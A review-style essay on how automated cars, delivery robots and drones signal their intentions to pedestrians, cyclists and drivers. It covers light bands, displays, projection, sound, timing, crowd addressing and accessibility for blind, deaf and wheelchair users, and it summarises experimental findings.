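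Tran and colleagues see this narrowing as a convergence on what is safe and usable. It could equally reflect cost, durability and lighting rules that governments wrote for ordinary cars. Designers may have kept the light bar because it is easy to build and get approved, even if it isn't the signal pedestrians understand best.

They respond to the dispute over necessity by asking when a signal is needed, for whom and in what form. They compare the dispute with the history of audible and vibrating signals at pedestrian crossings. Organisations of blind people in the United States once disagreed over whether these signals were needed at all, and the discussion later shifted to which crossings should have them. Turn signals and brake lights also began as optional additions to hand signals. The comparison shows that early disagreement need not last, but all these devices succeeded, so it cannot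 show that external interfaces will succeed.

### A procedure for deciding

The evidence supports starting from the movement and making each signal earn its place. A design team could work through five steps.

1. Improve the movement first, then watch people meet the machine without a signal. If they set off, wait and give way at the right moments, stop there.
2. Name the doubt that remains, such as "is this car going to stay put?" If an earlier or steadier stop would remove it, change the movement.
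3. Check that the software knows the answer and is committed to it.
4. Identify who has the doubt and whether they can perceive the signal in time. Someone who cannot see the vehicle gets nothing from its braking or from a lamp, and may need a sound.
5. Test the machine with and without the signal, including encounters in which it does not yield. Count the people who set off wrongly as well as the seconds saved.

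Applied to common encounters, the steps lead to different answers.

| Encounter | Does movement settle it? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Car braking steadily for a red light | Usually | No added signal |
| Car rolling slowly towards an unmarked crossing point | Often not | A stopping signal, once the car is committed |
| Car standing still because of a parked van | No | A waiting signal only if the car will hold until people are clear |
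| Delivery robot meeting one person on a wide pavement | Usually, if it turns early | No added signal |

A team has good reason to leave out a signal if people behave the same without it, if the software cannot reliably determine when the signal would be true, or if someone else in view could think it is meant for them. An increase in wrong starts should count far more than time saved. For example, with invented numbers, if a signal saves 0.9 seconds in each of 900 encounters where the car yields, it saves 13.5 minutes in total. If it also leads two more people to step out in 100 encounters where the car does not yield, the time saved cannot justify the added danger.

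## Choosing the channel, the place and the timing

When movement alone can't settle a bystander's doubt about a robot or vehicle, designers have to choose what kind of signal to add, where to put it and when to switch it on. *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) classified 70 concepts for such signals from before mid-2019 along 18 dimensions, including colour, placement and the number of people a signal can address. Of the 70, 68 relied at least partly on sight and 50 used only one channel. Most were for passenger cars (56) and addressed pedestrians (64).

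Later research has kept much the same emphasis. Tran and colleagues count 163 publications on light, 153 on displays, 47 on human-like features such as eyes, 44 on sound, 37 on projection onto the road, 27 on devices that pedestrians carry or wear, and 15 on roadside devices. These counts reflect researchers' interest, so a less-studied channel may still suit a particular job better than light.

### Lamps and light bands

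A light band is a strip of LEDs, usually across the front of the vehicle, that software can switch on, dim, pulse or light in segments. Other designs outline the body in light or add a brake light at the front. A light works at night, and it can work from farther away than a written word because an observer only has to notice that it is on or changing. It can express a few states, and designers most often choose to show that the vehicle is giving way (45 of the 70 concepts), driving on (23) or about to set off (20).

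Strong sunlight can wash out a lamp, but the bigger weakness is that people have to learn what its signals mean. A pulsing strip doesn't resemble stopping, so someone seeing it for the first time has to guess its meaning from what the car does next. According to the reviews that Tran and colleagues compared, this makes a common standard especially urgent for light. If one manufacturer's cars pulse their lamps when giving way and another's do so before setting off, experience with the first will mislead people about the second.

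### Displays and the size of words

Displays show text, symbols or moving pictures. *eHMI* (Carmona, Guindel and colleagues, 2021) describes some early examples. Nissan's IDS concept car showed messages on the windscreen, and the Swedish company Semcon put a smile on the front grille to show that the car had detected someone and would stop. Researchers have also displayed a walking figure or the car's speed. A symbol doesn't depend on a particular language, although people from different cultures may interpret it differently. Text is more exact for people who know the language and are close enough to read it.

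How close depends on the angle that a letter fills in the reader's view. A person with 20/20 eyesight can just recognise a letter that fills 5 arcminutes, an arcminute being a sixtieth of a degree. With 20/40 eyesight, the letter has to fill 10. For a car 40 metres away, that gives:

letter height = distance × tan(angle) = 40 m × tan(10/60°) = 0.116 m

The letters must therefore be about 12 centimetres tall, even if they are still, sharp and high in contrast. Someone glancing at a moving car needs larger letters, and twice that height is a reasonable target. The table shows how wide a display would have to be if each character, including its gap, is 0.8 times as wide as the letters are tall.

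| Message | Width at the 20/40 limit | Width at twice that size |
|---|---|---|
| WALK | 0.4 m | 0.7 m |
| STOPPING | 0.7 m | 1.5 m |
| I am slowing down; please go ahead | 3.2 m | 6.3 m |

A car is roughly 1.8 metres wide, so a sentence displayed across it needs much smaller letters than a single word. On a display 1.2 metres wide, the sentence in the last row would have letters 4.4 centimetres tall, which a person with 20/40 eyesight could begin to read from about 15 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers that distance in 1.1 seconds. Splitting the sentence over several lines allows larger letters but does not shorten the reading time.

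A moving car should therefore show one short word or none. Full sentences suit machines that people meet at close range and low speed. On a delivery robot three metres away, letters 9 millimetres high reach the same limit, so even a small screen can show a reason and a telephone number in letters large enough to read comfortably.

### Light projected onto the road

A projector or laser can draw a line, an arrow or a crosswalk on the road. Unlike a lamp on the body, it can show where something will happen, such as the path a car will take or the point where it will stop. Of the 70 early concepts, 12 used projection, most of them in front of the vehicle. Audi proposed projecting the word "Stop!" for pedestrians, and Jaguar Land Rover projected lines that showed upcoming turns.

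Projected markings are hard to see in daylight because the projector has to outshine the sun on the asphalt. Snow and puddles break up the image, and other cars and people can cover it. An adult whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground sees a marking 40 metres away almost edge-on, so a letter on the road has to be about 3 metres long to look as tall as a 12-centimetre letter on the car. Projection is better suited to short distances after dark, such as when a robot shows its next turn in a dim car park.

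### Sound

A loudspeaker reaches people who cannot see the vehicle, have their back to it or are looking at a phone. Twenty of the 70 concepts used sound. Of those that specified the type of sound, nine used tones or other abstract sounds and six used speech. A tone gets attention quickly but conveys little, while speech can convey more but takes longer and only works for people who know the language.

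Traffic noise can drown out sound signals, and if many vehicles make similar sounds, people cannot easily tell which one is addressing them. Kia and Volvo have proposed aiming sound at particular people to reduce this problem. Sound also bothers residents who do not need to hear it, so it is easiest to justify for rare events, such as a machine starting to reverse.

### Eyes, faces and arms

Designers use eyes and faces because people already know how to read them. Eyes on a car can turn towards a pedestrian to show that the car has detected them, or towards a side street to show that it is going to turn there. Jaguar's Virtual Eyes turned towards pedestrians, and Toyota's e-Palette concept had headlamps that looked like eyes.

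Eyes can look only one way at a time, and Dey and colleagues found that concepts using eyes can typically address just one person. Two people standing side by side may both think the eyes are looking at them. A smile is even vaguer, because it suggests goodwill but doesn't establish that the car will stop. Mechanical arms are better at showing direction because they can point, but they add moving parts. Only seven publications in the review deal with arms or other changes of shape.

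### Phones and roadside devices

A vehicle can also send a radio message to a pedestrian's phone or watch, which then vibrates or shows a warning. Few other methods can address one person in a crowd unmistakably. The message doesn't reach anyone whose device is missing, switched off or incompatible, and according to the reviews, it is unrealistic to expect pedestrians to carry a special device. Satellite positioning is also often wrong by several metres, which is too inaccurate to show whether a pedestrian is on the kerb or in the road.

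Roadside displays, on poles or in kerbstones, do not require bystanders to carry a personal device. They could also combine information from several vehicles, which a sign on one car cannot do. But they only help where a city has installed them, and they depend on every approaching vehicle reporting its plans correctly.

### Why cyan, and why not red or green

Red and green have clear meanings on a traffic light because the light always applies to the person facing it. On the front of a car, each color could be read in two ways that call for opposite actions. Green could mean "you may go" or "this car is going", and red could mean "stay where you are" or "this car is stopping".

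Vehicle-lighting rules also reserve red, green, amber, yellow, white and some blues for other purposes, but many concepts use these colours anyway. Among the 59 concepts whose colours Dey and colleagues could identify, white was the most common (37 per cent), followed by green (30 per cent), cyan or turquoise (29 per cent) and red (27 per cent). Only 25 of the 70 concepts clearly kept to the permitted colours.

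Cyan has become the favourite since then because it has no established meaning in traffic. People therefore have to learn what it means, and manufacturers and researchers already use it in different ways. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise marker lamps that show only that the automated system is in control, while researchers often use cyan bands to show that a car is giving way. A pedestrian who has learned that cyan means a car is giving way could step out in front of one that is only showing that it is automated. It would be safer to use the colour to show that the vehicle is automated and a separate pattern or symbol to show what it is going to do. The evidence for any particular colour is limited, as only 16 publications in the review studied colour itself.

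### Steady or moving light, and where to put it

A steady lamp suits a lasting condition, such as automated driving, while a change in brightness draws the eye and so suits an event, such as the decision to stop. Researchers have found that pedestrians start crossing sooner when a light band pulses, but this does not prove that pulsing itself is better. In the 2021 experiment by Dey, Matviienko and colleagues, for instance, the message changed along with the animation. A slow, even pulse is a sensible default because fast flashing resembles a hazard or emergency light, and a band that sweeps sideways resembles the animated turn signals on many newer cars.

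Designers most often put the display on the windscreen (20 of the 70 concepts), followed by the bumper (12), the roof and the grille (11 each). People look for a driver through the windscreen, and *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which some pedestrians began looking there when the vehicle was about 25 metres away. However, a display on the glass can block the view of passengers and of the cameras behind it. A roof display is visible over parked cars, while a bumper display is hidden by the vehicle in front. People standing beside a stopped car cannot see its front, so a message such as "waiting" needs to appear on the sides too.

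### When to switch the signal on

A signal should come on once the software has committed to an action, and early enough for people to use it when deciding what to do. It should stay on until the action is over. A car that uses a light to show it is waiting needs to signal its departure before it moves, because switching the light off as it pulls away gives no warning.

Most designs use a fixed distance or the start of braking as the trigger. Sun and colleagues tried an alternative in virtual reality, a display that appeared only when the software inferred that the car and the pedestrian had different ideas about who would go first. The software estimates when each will reach the point where their paths cross. It compares these times with boundaries learned from 275 real encounters that drones had filmed at German junctions, and gives each party a value between 0 (set to give way) and 1 (set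 to go first). It then combines the two values:

cooperation score = v × (1 − p) + p × (1 − v)

Here v is the car's value and p is the pedestrian's, and the display comes on when the score is below 0.9. If v is 0.05 and p is 0.95, the score is 0.905 and the display stays off, because both agree that the pedestrian will go first. If both values are 0.1, each is waiting for the other, so the score drops to 0.18 and the display comes on. The score is also 0.18 when both values are 0.9, because both intend to go.

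Thirty-two people used a handheld controller to walk across a virtual two-lane street. An automated car approached at 7 metres a second (25 km/h) while a human-driven car came the other way. In half the trials, the automated car began braking 15 metres away and stopped. The car had either no display, a display that came on at 25 metres, or the adaptive display. Both displays showed WALK when the car was giving way and DON'T WALK when it was not.

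| When the car gave way | No display | On at 25 m | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the car until starting to cross | 6.90 s | 5.44 s | 4.79 s |
| Time spent hesitating | 5.62 s | 4.23 s | 3.45 s |
| Length of the whole encounter | 10.06 s | 8.77 s | 7.63 s |
| Separate looks at the car | 2.41 | 2.13 | 1.78 |
| Self-rated attention to surroundings (0–10) | 7.31 | 6.25 | 7.00 |

The adaptive display came on in every trial in which the car gave way, so its advantage over the fixed display in those trials must have come from its timing. One participant first looked at the car after the fixed message had appeared, then paused to take it in. With the adaptive display, the same person set off a second after the message appeared.

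The advantage over the fixed display is less certain than the advantage over no display. If the results are treated as coming from separate groups, the 0.65-second difference in starting time is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.55 seconds. The 1.14-second difference in encounter length is about twice its standard error.

When the car did not give way, the adaptive display came on in only 17 of 32 trials. People began to stop after 2.17 seconds, compared with 2.96 with the fixed display and 3.04 with no display. The safety results were mixed. People left larger time gaps to the human-driven car with the adaptive display than with the fixed one (an average of 3.25 seconds against 2.86), perhaps because they paid more attention to the rest of the street. But they left smaller gaps to the automated car.

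An adaptive signal makes a blank display ambiguous, a drawback that a short experiment cannot reveal. The blank display might mean that the car is not stopping, that it is stopping but its software has classified the pedestrian as already aware of this, or that the display is broken. If every car that gives way shows a signal, people can learn not to count on a car without one to stop. In the experiment, people were also told to walk while a human-driven car was approaching in the other lane. A fixed trigger with a description such as "stopping" is the safer choice until someone tests adaptive signals over many encounters.

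### What companies have put on the street

Waymo has gradually added signals to its cars, according to Tran and colleagues. In 2020 it introduced a roof dome with LEDs that display an identifier so that riders can find their car. By 2023 the dome also showed yellow and green symbols about pedestrians crossing and people getting in or out, and warned cyclists when a door was about to open. Waymo also added audio alerts for emergency crews and a high-pitched melody that helps riders with low vision find their car. In 2025 it added the legally required reversing beeps.

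Much of this concerns picking up riders and keeping other traffic clear of them. Tran and colleagues do not list a direct promise to a waiting pedestrian that the car will stop among the functions. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, relies on coloured lights and ordinary turn signals. The shuttle maker Navya and the start-up Drive.ai tried text, symbols and emoji instead. WeRide, a Chinese company, uses a normal horn, in keeping with local driving habits.

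Coco's delivery robots have lights, flags and operating sounds, which make a low machine easier to notice. Kiwibot and Serve Robotics add eyes, emoji or screens, which make the robot look friendly and may help people guess where it is going. Screens can also carry advertising, and Kiwibot has explored using its robots as mobile billboards. Advertisements compete for attention with messages about movement, so a robot that carries both should show only the movement message when someone is in its path.

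### Drones

A drone with several rotors can fly sideways or backwards as easily as forwards, so the way it faces reveals little about where it will go next. In *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots* (2015), Daniel Szafir, Bilge Mutlu and Terrence Fong put a ring of lights around a small drone and tried four ways of showing its direction, modelled on a car's turn signal, a beacon, the glow of a jet engine and a pair of eyes. Three of the four helped people predict the drone's path faster and more accurately than they did without a signal. However, the viewers were indoors and watching for the signal. Someone in a garden would see the drone from below, perhaps against a bright sky, and would first have to notice the lights.

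### Signals that language models write

Designers normally decide in advance what a signal will look like in each situation. Researchers have begun using language models instead, either to design movements and light patterns or to write the text on a display.

Xia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Automating eHMI Action Design with LLMs for Automated Vehicle Communication*, asked four models and two human experts to express eight messages, such as "I am stuck. Could you please help me out?" They had to express each message with a pair of eyes, a mechanical arm, a bar of 15 lights or a series of facial expressions. The researchers turned all 320 designs into video clips, and 40 people rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each clip expressed its message.

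The best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 2.73, almost the same as the experts' 2.77, and the other models scored between 2.40 and 2.56. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the main finding is that neither people nor models could express these messages well without words, even though the raters had read the intended message first, which a person on the street could not do. The experts' arm designs did best, at 3.11, probably because many of the messages involved a direction.

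A follow-up, *See2Refine* (Xia, Gui and colleagues, 2026), trained a small model on the judgements of another AI model that watched the clips. In each of three rounds, the small model proposed several designs, the other model rated them, and training favoured the higher-rated ones. Eighteen people then rated videos of the eyes and the light bar. They scored the small model's designs nearly 8 per cent higher than those it produced before training, but below those of three commercial models. Training also raised the share of light-bar designs that the software could not run from almost zero to 11 per cent.

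Other systems write text for drivers. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, have a model turn the planner's decision to decelerate into "I am slowing down; please go ahead." They tested the complete system in a driving simulator and report that it was safer, smoother and more efficient than conventional methods. The words "I am slowing down" follow from the decision, but "please go ahead" is an instruction that the model added, and deceleration alone does not make it safe for anyone to go.

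Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Interact, Instruct to Improve*, found that a language model reasons too slowly to steer a car in traffic. In their system, a faster component retrieves an action from a memory of similar encounters, while the language model estimates the other driver's style and writes the message for the display. They report that the system worked in field tests with human drivers. But because separate components choose the action and write the message, the two can disagree, so the software needs to check each message against the planned path before showing it.

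None of these studies measured whether pedestrians crossed more safely in front of a real vehicle. Generating new signals for each encounter also makes them hard to learn, because people can learn what a light pattern means only if it stays the same. Using a model at the design stage is more promising. It can propose hundreds of signals, and a team can test the best ones on people and program the vehicle with the few that those people understood.

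## Serving crowds, mixed traffic and people with different abilities

A car travelling at 30 km/h begins to brake evenly for Ana, who is waiting to cross 25 metres ahead, and a light band around its body starts to pulse. Ben, who also wants to cross, is only 10 metres ahead of the car and sees the same pulse. It correctly shows that the car is stopping, but the car will still be moving at about 23 km/h when it passes him. A cyclist riding between the car and the kerb may think the car is letting bicycles through and ride into Ana's path. The driver behind, who cannot see Ana, may overtake, assuming the car has broken down.

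*Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) reviews 54 papers that discuss signals in traffic with several vehicles or pedestrians. The most common problem, raised in 30 of them, was that it can be unclear whom a signal is for. Only 16 of the 54 papers reported experiments. In one of these, a signal with no particular direction made people more willing to cross than no signal did, even when the car was giving way to someone else. In a study of a space shared by cars and pedestrians, most participants made the opposite mistake, noticing a light signal but not thinking it was meant for them, although nobody else was there.

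### Making clear whom a signal is for

The simplest remedy is to describe only what the car is doing, because a description is not an instruction to step into the road. But Ben still has to work out where the car will stop, and he cannot tell that from a pulsing light or the word "stopping".

Directional signals can single out a person, but people have to notice a small detail and interpret it. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) describes a disc-shaped display, visible from every side, whose eyes and dots acknowledge several pedestrians or groups at once. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026), six deaf or hard-of-hearing people and six specialists compared six visual designs. An indicator that pointed at the detected pedestrian came last in their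 ranking, and they rated it more than twice as mentally demanding as a plain light band.

A line projected onto the road could show Ben that the car will stop beyond him. But projections are hard to see in daylight and apply only to the lane they cover. In one virtual-reality study, people using projected crosswalks stood longer in the first lane while waiting for the next lane to clear.

A phone or other personal device can send Ana a message that Ben never sees, but only if she carries one. In another study, participants considered the message "I can see you" more reliable when it came from the car than from a phone. People disliked a system that combined street lights, a printed hand on the car and a phone alert, because they waited for all three before crossing.

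Better timing would solve Ben's problem without new hardware. If the software has detected him, it can wait to switch on the band until the car has passed him. That takes about 1.4 seconds, which leaves Ana 4.6 of the 6 seconds before the car stops. The drawback is that she gets the signal later, when she can already see more of the braking.

The driver behind needs a different message, because the danger is that they don't know someone is crossing. In *How to Design the eHMI of AVs for Urgent Warning*, 31 people watched a video from a driver's viewpoint and moved a slider to show how willing they were to stop. The automated car's signal came on four seconds before a pedestrian came into view. Without a signal, people reacted only once they could see the pedestrian, but they reacted sooner with any of three light designs. A signal that misleads Ben could therefore protect Ana from an overtaking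 car, which is a reason to control the front and rear of a light band separately.

### One light band for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

Giving pedestrians, cyclists and drivers separate signals would clutter the vehicle, so Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested in *eHMI for All* whether one design could serve all three. A cyan light band on all four sides of a virtual car pulsed slowly when the car gave way. Forty people met the car as pedestrians, as cyclists on a stationary bicycle and as drivers with a steering wheel and pedals.

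The pedestrians crossed a two-lane road. The cyclists rode straight on where automated cars were turning right across their path. The drivers turned left at an unmarked junction where each of three cars had to wait for another, so nobody clearly had priority. In each role, participants met the car with nobody else nearby, with people standing around, and with someone crossing their path. They faced each of these situations with and without the light band, which made 18 trials each.

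| Measure | No signal | Light band |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Feeling of safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understanding (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.05 s | 13.79 s |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.84 s | 20.24 s |

With the signal, ratings improved in all three roles, but drivers entered the junction sooner, cyclists entered later, and pedestrians' timing did not change significantly. Cyclists also trusted the car less than pedestrians did (3.21 against 3.53). Colley and colleagues suggest that cyclists' higher speed and longer stopping distance make misjudgements more serious, though the simulator's slow brakes may have contributed.

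Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can work for everyone. The results support using the same light for different road users, but they do not solve the addressing problem. The signalling car was always giving way to the participant, so nobody was in Ben's position, and no car signalled and then drove on. Colley and colleagues say they left the light unexplained to test whether it was intuitive, but participants read in the instructions, reproduced in the appendix, that the strip would blink "as soon as the vehicle intends to let you cross". The study therefore shows how people respond to a light just after reading what it means.

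The participants were also a narrow group for a study with this title. They were 21 to 30 years old, held driving licences and had normal or corrected vision.

### Streets where only some cars signal

For years to come, cars with signals will share roads with cars that have none. *Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk-warning eHMI penetration rates in vehicle platoons* (Yang, Sun and colleagues) compared lines of cars in which none, half or all had a light showing how risky it was to cross. Twenty-four people watched videos of the traffic and chose which gaps to cross in. The cars travelled at 30 or 36 km/h, with gaps of 2 to 6 seconds.

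To measure mental workload, the researchers had participants count occasional high-pitched tones while they watched. The brain's electrical response to these tones is weaker when a person has less attention to spare.

When every car had a light, people distinguished better between short and long gaps than when no car had one, with no significant change in workload or situation awareness. When only half the cars had lights, workload was higher and situation awareness lower than when all did. People also crossed less often in front of the equipped cars. A street where only some cars have lights could therefore be harder to interpret than one where all do, even if each light is accurate.

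A companion experiment, *Assessing the Impact of Risk-Warning eHMI Information Content on Pedestrian Mental Workload* (2025), tested whether a simpler light would help. The full version was green when the car was at least 5.1 seconds away, yellow from 5.1 to 3.7 seconds, and red below that. Five simpler versions left out one or two colours. Twelve people saw lines of cars in which every car had a light, and another 12 saw lines in which only half did. A recording fault lost one person's crossing choices.

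Most of the simpler versions made people less sensitive to the length of the gap. Yellow was a particular problem because participants could not tell whether it meant safe or dangerous. A green light alone did about as well as all three colours, but none of the simpler versions reduced workload in lines where only half the cars had signals. The paper suggests giving cars with signals their own lanes, which few cities could do on ordinary streets.

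Both experiments were small and used videos of cars that never slowed down. They are a good reason to test any new signal in mixed traffic, but they cannot show how much harm the signal would do on a real street if only some cars had it.

### Spaces without lanes or priority

In a shared space, planners remove kerbs and markings such as centre lines so that people and vehicles use the same surface. People negotiate who goes first instead of following formal rules. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, a 2023 review, notes that automated shuttles and pods often operate in such places, including campuses and city centres.

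In a virtual-reality study that the review describes, people were more willing to cross through a given gap between slow automated pods in a shared space than on a single-lane road. But they felt less safe in the shared space because they did not know which way the pods would go. Video from three real deployments showed pedestrians in a shared space changing their paths to avoid automated vehicles. On conventional roads, pedestrians tended to cross in front of the vehicles, probably because those roads had zebra crossings.

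In spaces without lanes, people need to know where a vehicle is heading as well as whether it will stop. They also approach from every side, so only some of them can see a display on its front. Moving slowly and steadily and turning early works better in these spaces than a signal designed for a crossing.

Shared spaces with a level surface also remove the kerb, which many blind people use to find the edge of the road with a cane or their feet. Eye contact and gestures, which sighted people use to negotiate, don't help them either.

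### Blind and deaf pedestrians

Few studies include disabled people. Tran and colleagues reviewed 620 publications and found only 11 that focus on ability and 10 on culture, compared with 30 on age and 43 on traffic with several vehicles or pedestrians. The 11 cover wheelchair users, people with impaired vision and several other groups, so there are only a few studies of any one group.

Blind pedestrians cannot see a car brake, and an electric car makes little noise as it slows down. They need a sound that indicates where the car is and whether it has stopped. Xu and colleagues summarise a workshop in which blind and low-vision people preferred speech to other sounds. In a virtual reality follow-up, spoken messages with more content appeared to reduce mental effort. A message that is too long for a sighted person at a kerb may therefore suit someone who has no other way to get the information.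 But when two cars with spoken messages arrived together in one experiment, some people heard only one message or an echo.

People with low vision may see a large shape or a change in brightness but be unable to read a word. They benefit from high contrast and from sound that repeats the visual message.

Deaf pedestrians can see a car brake but may not hear one approaching from behind or from the side. Hearing aids do not reliably restore the ability to tell where a sound is coming from, and can make it worse. Deaf people often seek eye contact with drivers and use gestures to ask them to slow down. They can't do this with a driverless car, so a clear sign that the car has detected them may matter more to them than to other pedestrians.

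Xu and colleagues had 32 people, 16 of them deaf or hard of hearing, cross a virtual street in front of an automated car that always stopped for them. The car showed a light band alone, a light band with the words SLOWING and STOPPED, a light band with a standing or walking figure, or no visual signal. Each version came with and without speech.

| Visual signal | Mean time until stepping into the road |
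|---|---|
| None | 7.10 s |
| Light band | 6.36 s |
| Light band and words | 6.03 s |
| Light band and figure | 6.09 s |

Speech raised trust from 3.74 to 4.08 out of 5 but did not significantly change when people stepped out. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the car for an average of 4.95 seconds, compared with 3.32 for hearing participants. The deaf and hard-of-hearing group was about 20 years older on average, so hearing may not explain the whole difference.

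No single channel suits everyone. In an online study with people who have intellectual disabilities, sound alone did worse than a display alone or both together. Participants in Xu and colleagues' focus groups wanted two kinds of visual signal, because someone with dyslexia may prefer a light while someone who is colour-blind may need a word or symbol.

### Eye height, pavement width and walking speed

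A wheelchair user and a child of about eight both have their eyes roughly 1.2 metres above the ground. If either is one metre behind a parked car 1.5 metres tall, their line of sight over its roof rises 0.3 metres per metre, so ten metres away they can see only what is more than 4.2 metres above the road. A standing adult could see a display on an approaching car's roof, but the wheelchair user or child could not, unless they could see through the parked car's windows. The approaching car therefore has to slow down before it reaches a place where parked cars could hide people, whatever signal it carries.

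Delivery robots can also block a wheelchair user's way. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a Starship robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed. The traffic light was changing, and she had to force her chair up the kerb beside the ramp. The university paused the robot trial.

An explanation on the robot would not have helped her. A robot 0.6 metres wide at the very edge of a ramp 1.2 metres wide leaves 0.6 metres, and many wheelchairs need about 0.7. People who plan the robot's route should therefore mark every kerb ramp and narrow stretch of pavement as a place where it must not stop, and provide a way for it to back out if someone is coming.

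Children may be unable to read a word on a display, and may take a friendly face or a green light as permission to run. Colley and colleagues list children's interpretation of signals among the unsolved problems. Steady braking and a complete stop are safer than a message a child has to interpret.

Older adults often walk more slowly, so a signal that is accurate about a car's arrival time can still mislead them about whether to cross. If a light is green when a car is 5.1 seconds away, someone who crosses a 3.5-metre lane at 1.2 metres a second has 2.2 seconds to spare, but someone walking at 0.8 metres a second has only 0.7. Because a light based on arrival time depends on an assumed walking speed, its designers should set it for slow walkers or avoid presenting it as advice to cross.

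Culture matters because people interpret signals according to local rules and habits. Colley and colleagues studied drivers at a junction where German law gives priority to traffic from the right. A driver from a country where the first car to arrive goes first might understand the same pulsing light differently. Because so few studies have examined culture, a company should retest its signal in each country instead of assuming that people there will understand it the same way.

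### What audible crossings can teach

In the United States, the American Council of the Blind campaigned for audible crossing signals, while the National Federation of the Blind long opposed installing them widely. The Federation argued that trained blind travellers can tell from the sound of traffic when to cross, and that loud signals mask that sound. The Council pointed to junctions where the sound of traffic does not give enough information.

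Each argument holds in some places. At a simple junction with steady traffic, a blind person can cross when they hear the cars beside them set off. At a wide junction with separate turning phases, that sound may come from cars turning across their path. Late at night there may be no cars to listen to. A blind person with hearing loss in one ear may need a signal at a junction where another blind person does not.

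Many early signals played a bird call from an overhead loudspeaker, which could leave people unsure which crossing it was for. Newer ones have a quiet locating tone at the push button and an arrow that points along the crossing and vibrates when the walk signal is on. Deafblind people can feel the arrow, and the tone disturbs fewer neighbours. US federal accessibility guidelines published in 2023 call for such devices at new and altered crossings that have pedestrian signals.

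A car cannot offer people a fixed post to touch, but its designers can still learn from the dispute. Even if a blind participant crosses safely at one quiet junction, the car may still need to make a sound elsewhere. Trials should include people with different skills, at both easy and difficult crossings.

### A check for lost senses and blocked views

A design team can find many of these gaps before recruiting participants by writing down one message, listing every channel that carries it, and crossing out the channels each person cannot use. The table shows the result for a car stopping at a crossing. The car brakes visibly, pulses a light band on all sides, shows STOPPING on its front and plays the same word aloud.

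| Person | What fails | What still delivers the message |
|---|---|---|
| Blind adult | Visible braking, light, written word | Speech |
| Adult with low vision | Written word, perhaps the light in sunshine | Speech, and braking at close range |
| Deaf adult | Speech | Braking, light, written word |
| Older adult with some hearing loss | Speech in traffic noise | Braking, light, written word |
| Child who cannot read | Written word | Braking, speech |
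| Wheelchair user behind a parked van | Braking, light, written word | Speech |
| Cyclist beside the car | Written word | Braking, side light, speech |
| Deaf child behind a parked van | Everything | Nothing |

The team should then repeat the check for the street at its worst, with heavy traffic noise and low sun. The noise makes speech inaudible, so the blind adult and the wheelchair user also get no message. Another lamp would not help any of the three people now without a message. A louder voice might reach two of them, but everyone else on the street would hear it too.

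When the car has no way left to tell people what it is doing, it has to keep them safe without relying on their understanding. It should approach slowly enough to stop if someone appears from behind the van, and once it has stopped, it should stay still until its sensors show that the way ahead is clear.

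## Explaining a stop, a hesitation or a request for help

In September 2022, a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove under police tape in Los Angeles while a person was steering it. It had just finished a delivery and reached a junction near Hollywood High School, where police were responding to a suspected shooting. According to TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have* (2022), company policy required a remote operator to monitor and assist the robot at every junction. The operator stopped at the tape, then drove on after bystanders lifted the tape and apparently waved the robot through. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the robot would never have crossed on its own.

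People on the pavement had no way of knowing this. The man who filmed the robot told Gizmodo that it kept trying to get round the tape until a cameraman lifted the tape. According to Vice, onlookers in the video joked that the robot might be carrying a bomb. More than two years later, Yu and colleagues still described the robot itself as having decided to cross.

Whoever lifted the tape was probably trying to help a robot that looked stuck. A screen reading "Stopped at police tape, please leave it in place" might have prevented this by showing that the robot was supposed to stop.

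A stationary robot gives people time to read such a message, but the software or the operator must first identify the problem. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* describes two robots that crashed into glass bus shelters within three days. One had lost three sensors at once. The other's sensors had trouble detecting the glass in dull light, and a remote operator chose to steer through the shelter. A robot can only report uncertainty that its software has registered, so it can't warn anyone about glass it hasn't detected.

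### A robot that showed what it was unsure about

Yu and colleagues built their robot with flip-open lenses to report doubts of that kind. It was a white box about 60 centimetres long and high, with an "on delivery" sign. They tested it for 15.5 hours at three places on their Sydney campus: a pavement, a main pedestrian path and a courtyard. They report a total of nine days, but the days they list for each place add up to 11.

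One researcher steered the robot by remote control to a puddle with leaves in it and stopped it there, as if the software could not tell whether it was safe to go on. The lenses opened to show the robot's view of the puddle, a description of the problem and a request for help, which people could answer by speaking. A second researcher listened over a video call and displayed prepared replies such as "Thank you". Once someone had helped, the robot drove on.

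Few people helped the robot. The researchers recorded 29 episodes of help, 12 by individuals and 17 by groups, while their estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,000 people walked past. Most passers-by did not notice the robot. During the study the researchers added a flagpole that waved, turned and nodded towards people, and later a two-note beep.

| Place | Signals | Hours | Episodes of help | Episodes per hour |
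|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | Lenses | 3.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Pavement | Lenses and flag | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Main path | Lenses and flag | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Main path | Lenses, flag and beep | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Courtyard | Lenses and flag | 3.5 | 5 | 1.4 |

The beep made more people glance at the robot, but neither addition clearly brought more help. The size of the crowd made more difference, with about one episode for every 930 passers-by on the busy main path and about one for every 200 at the other two places.

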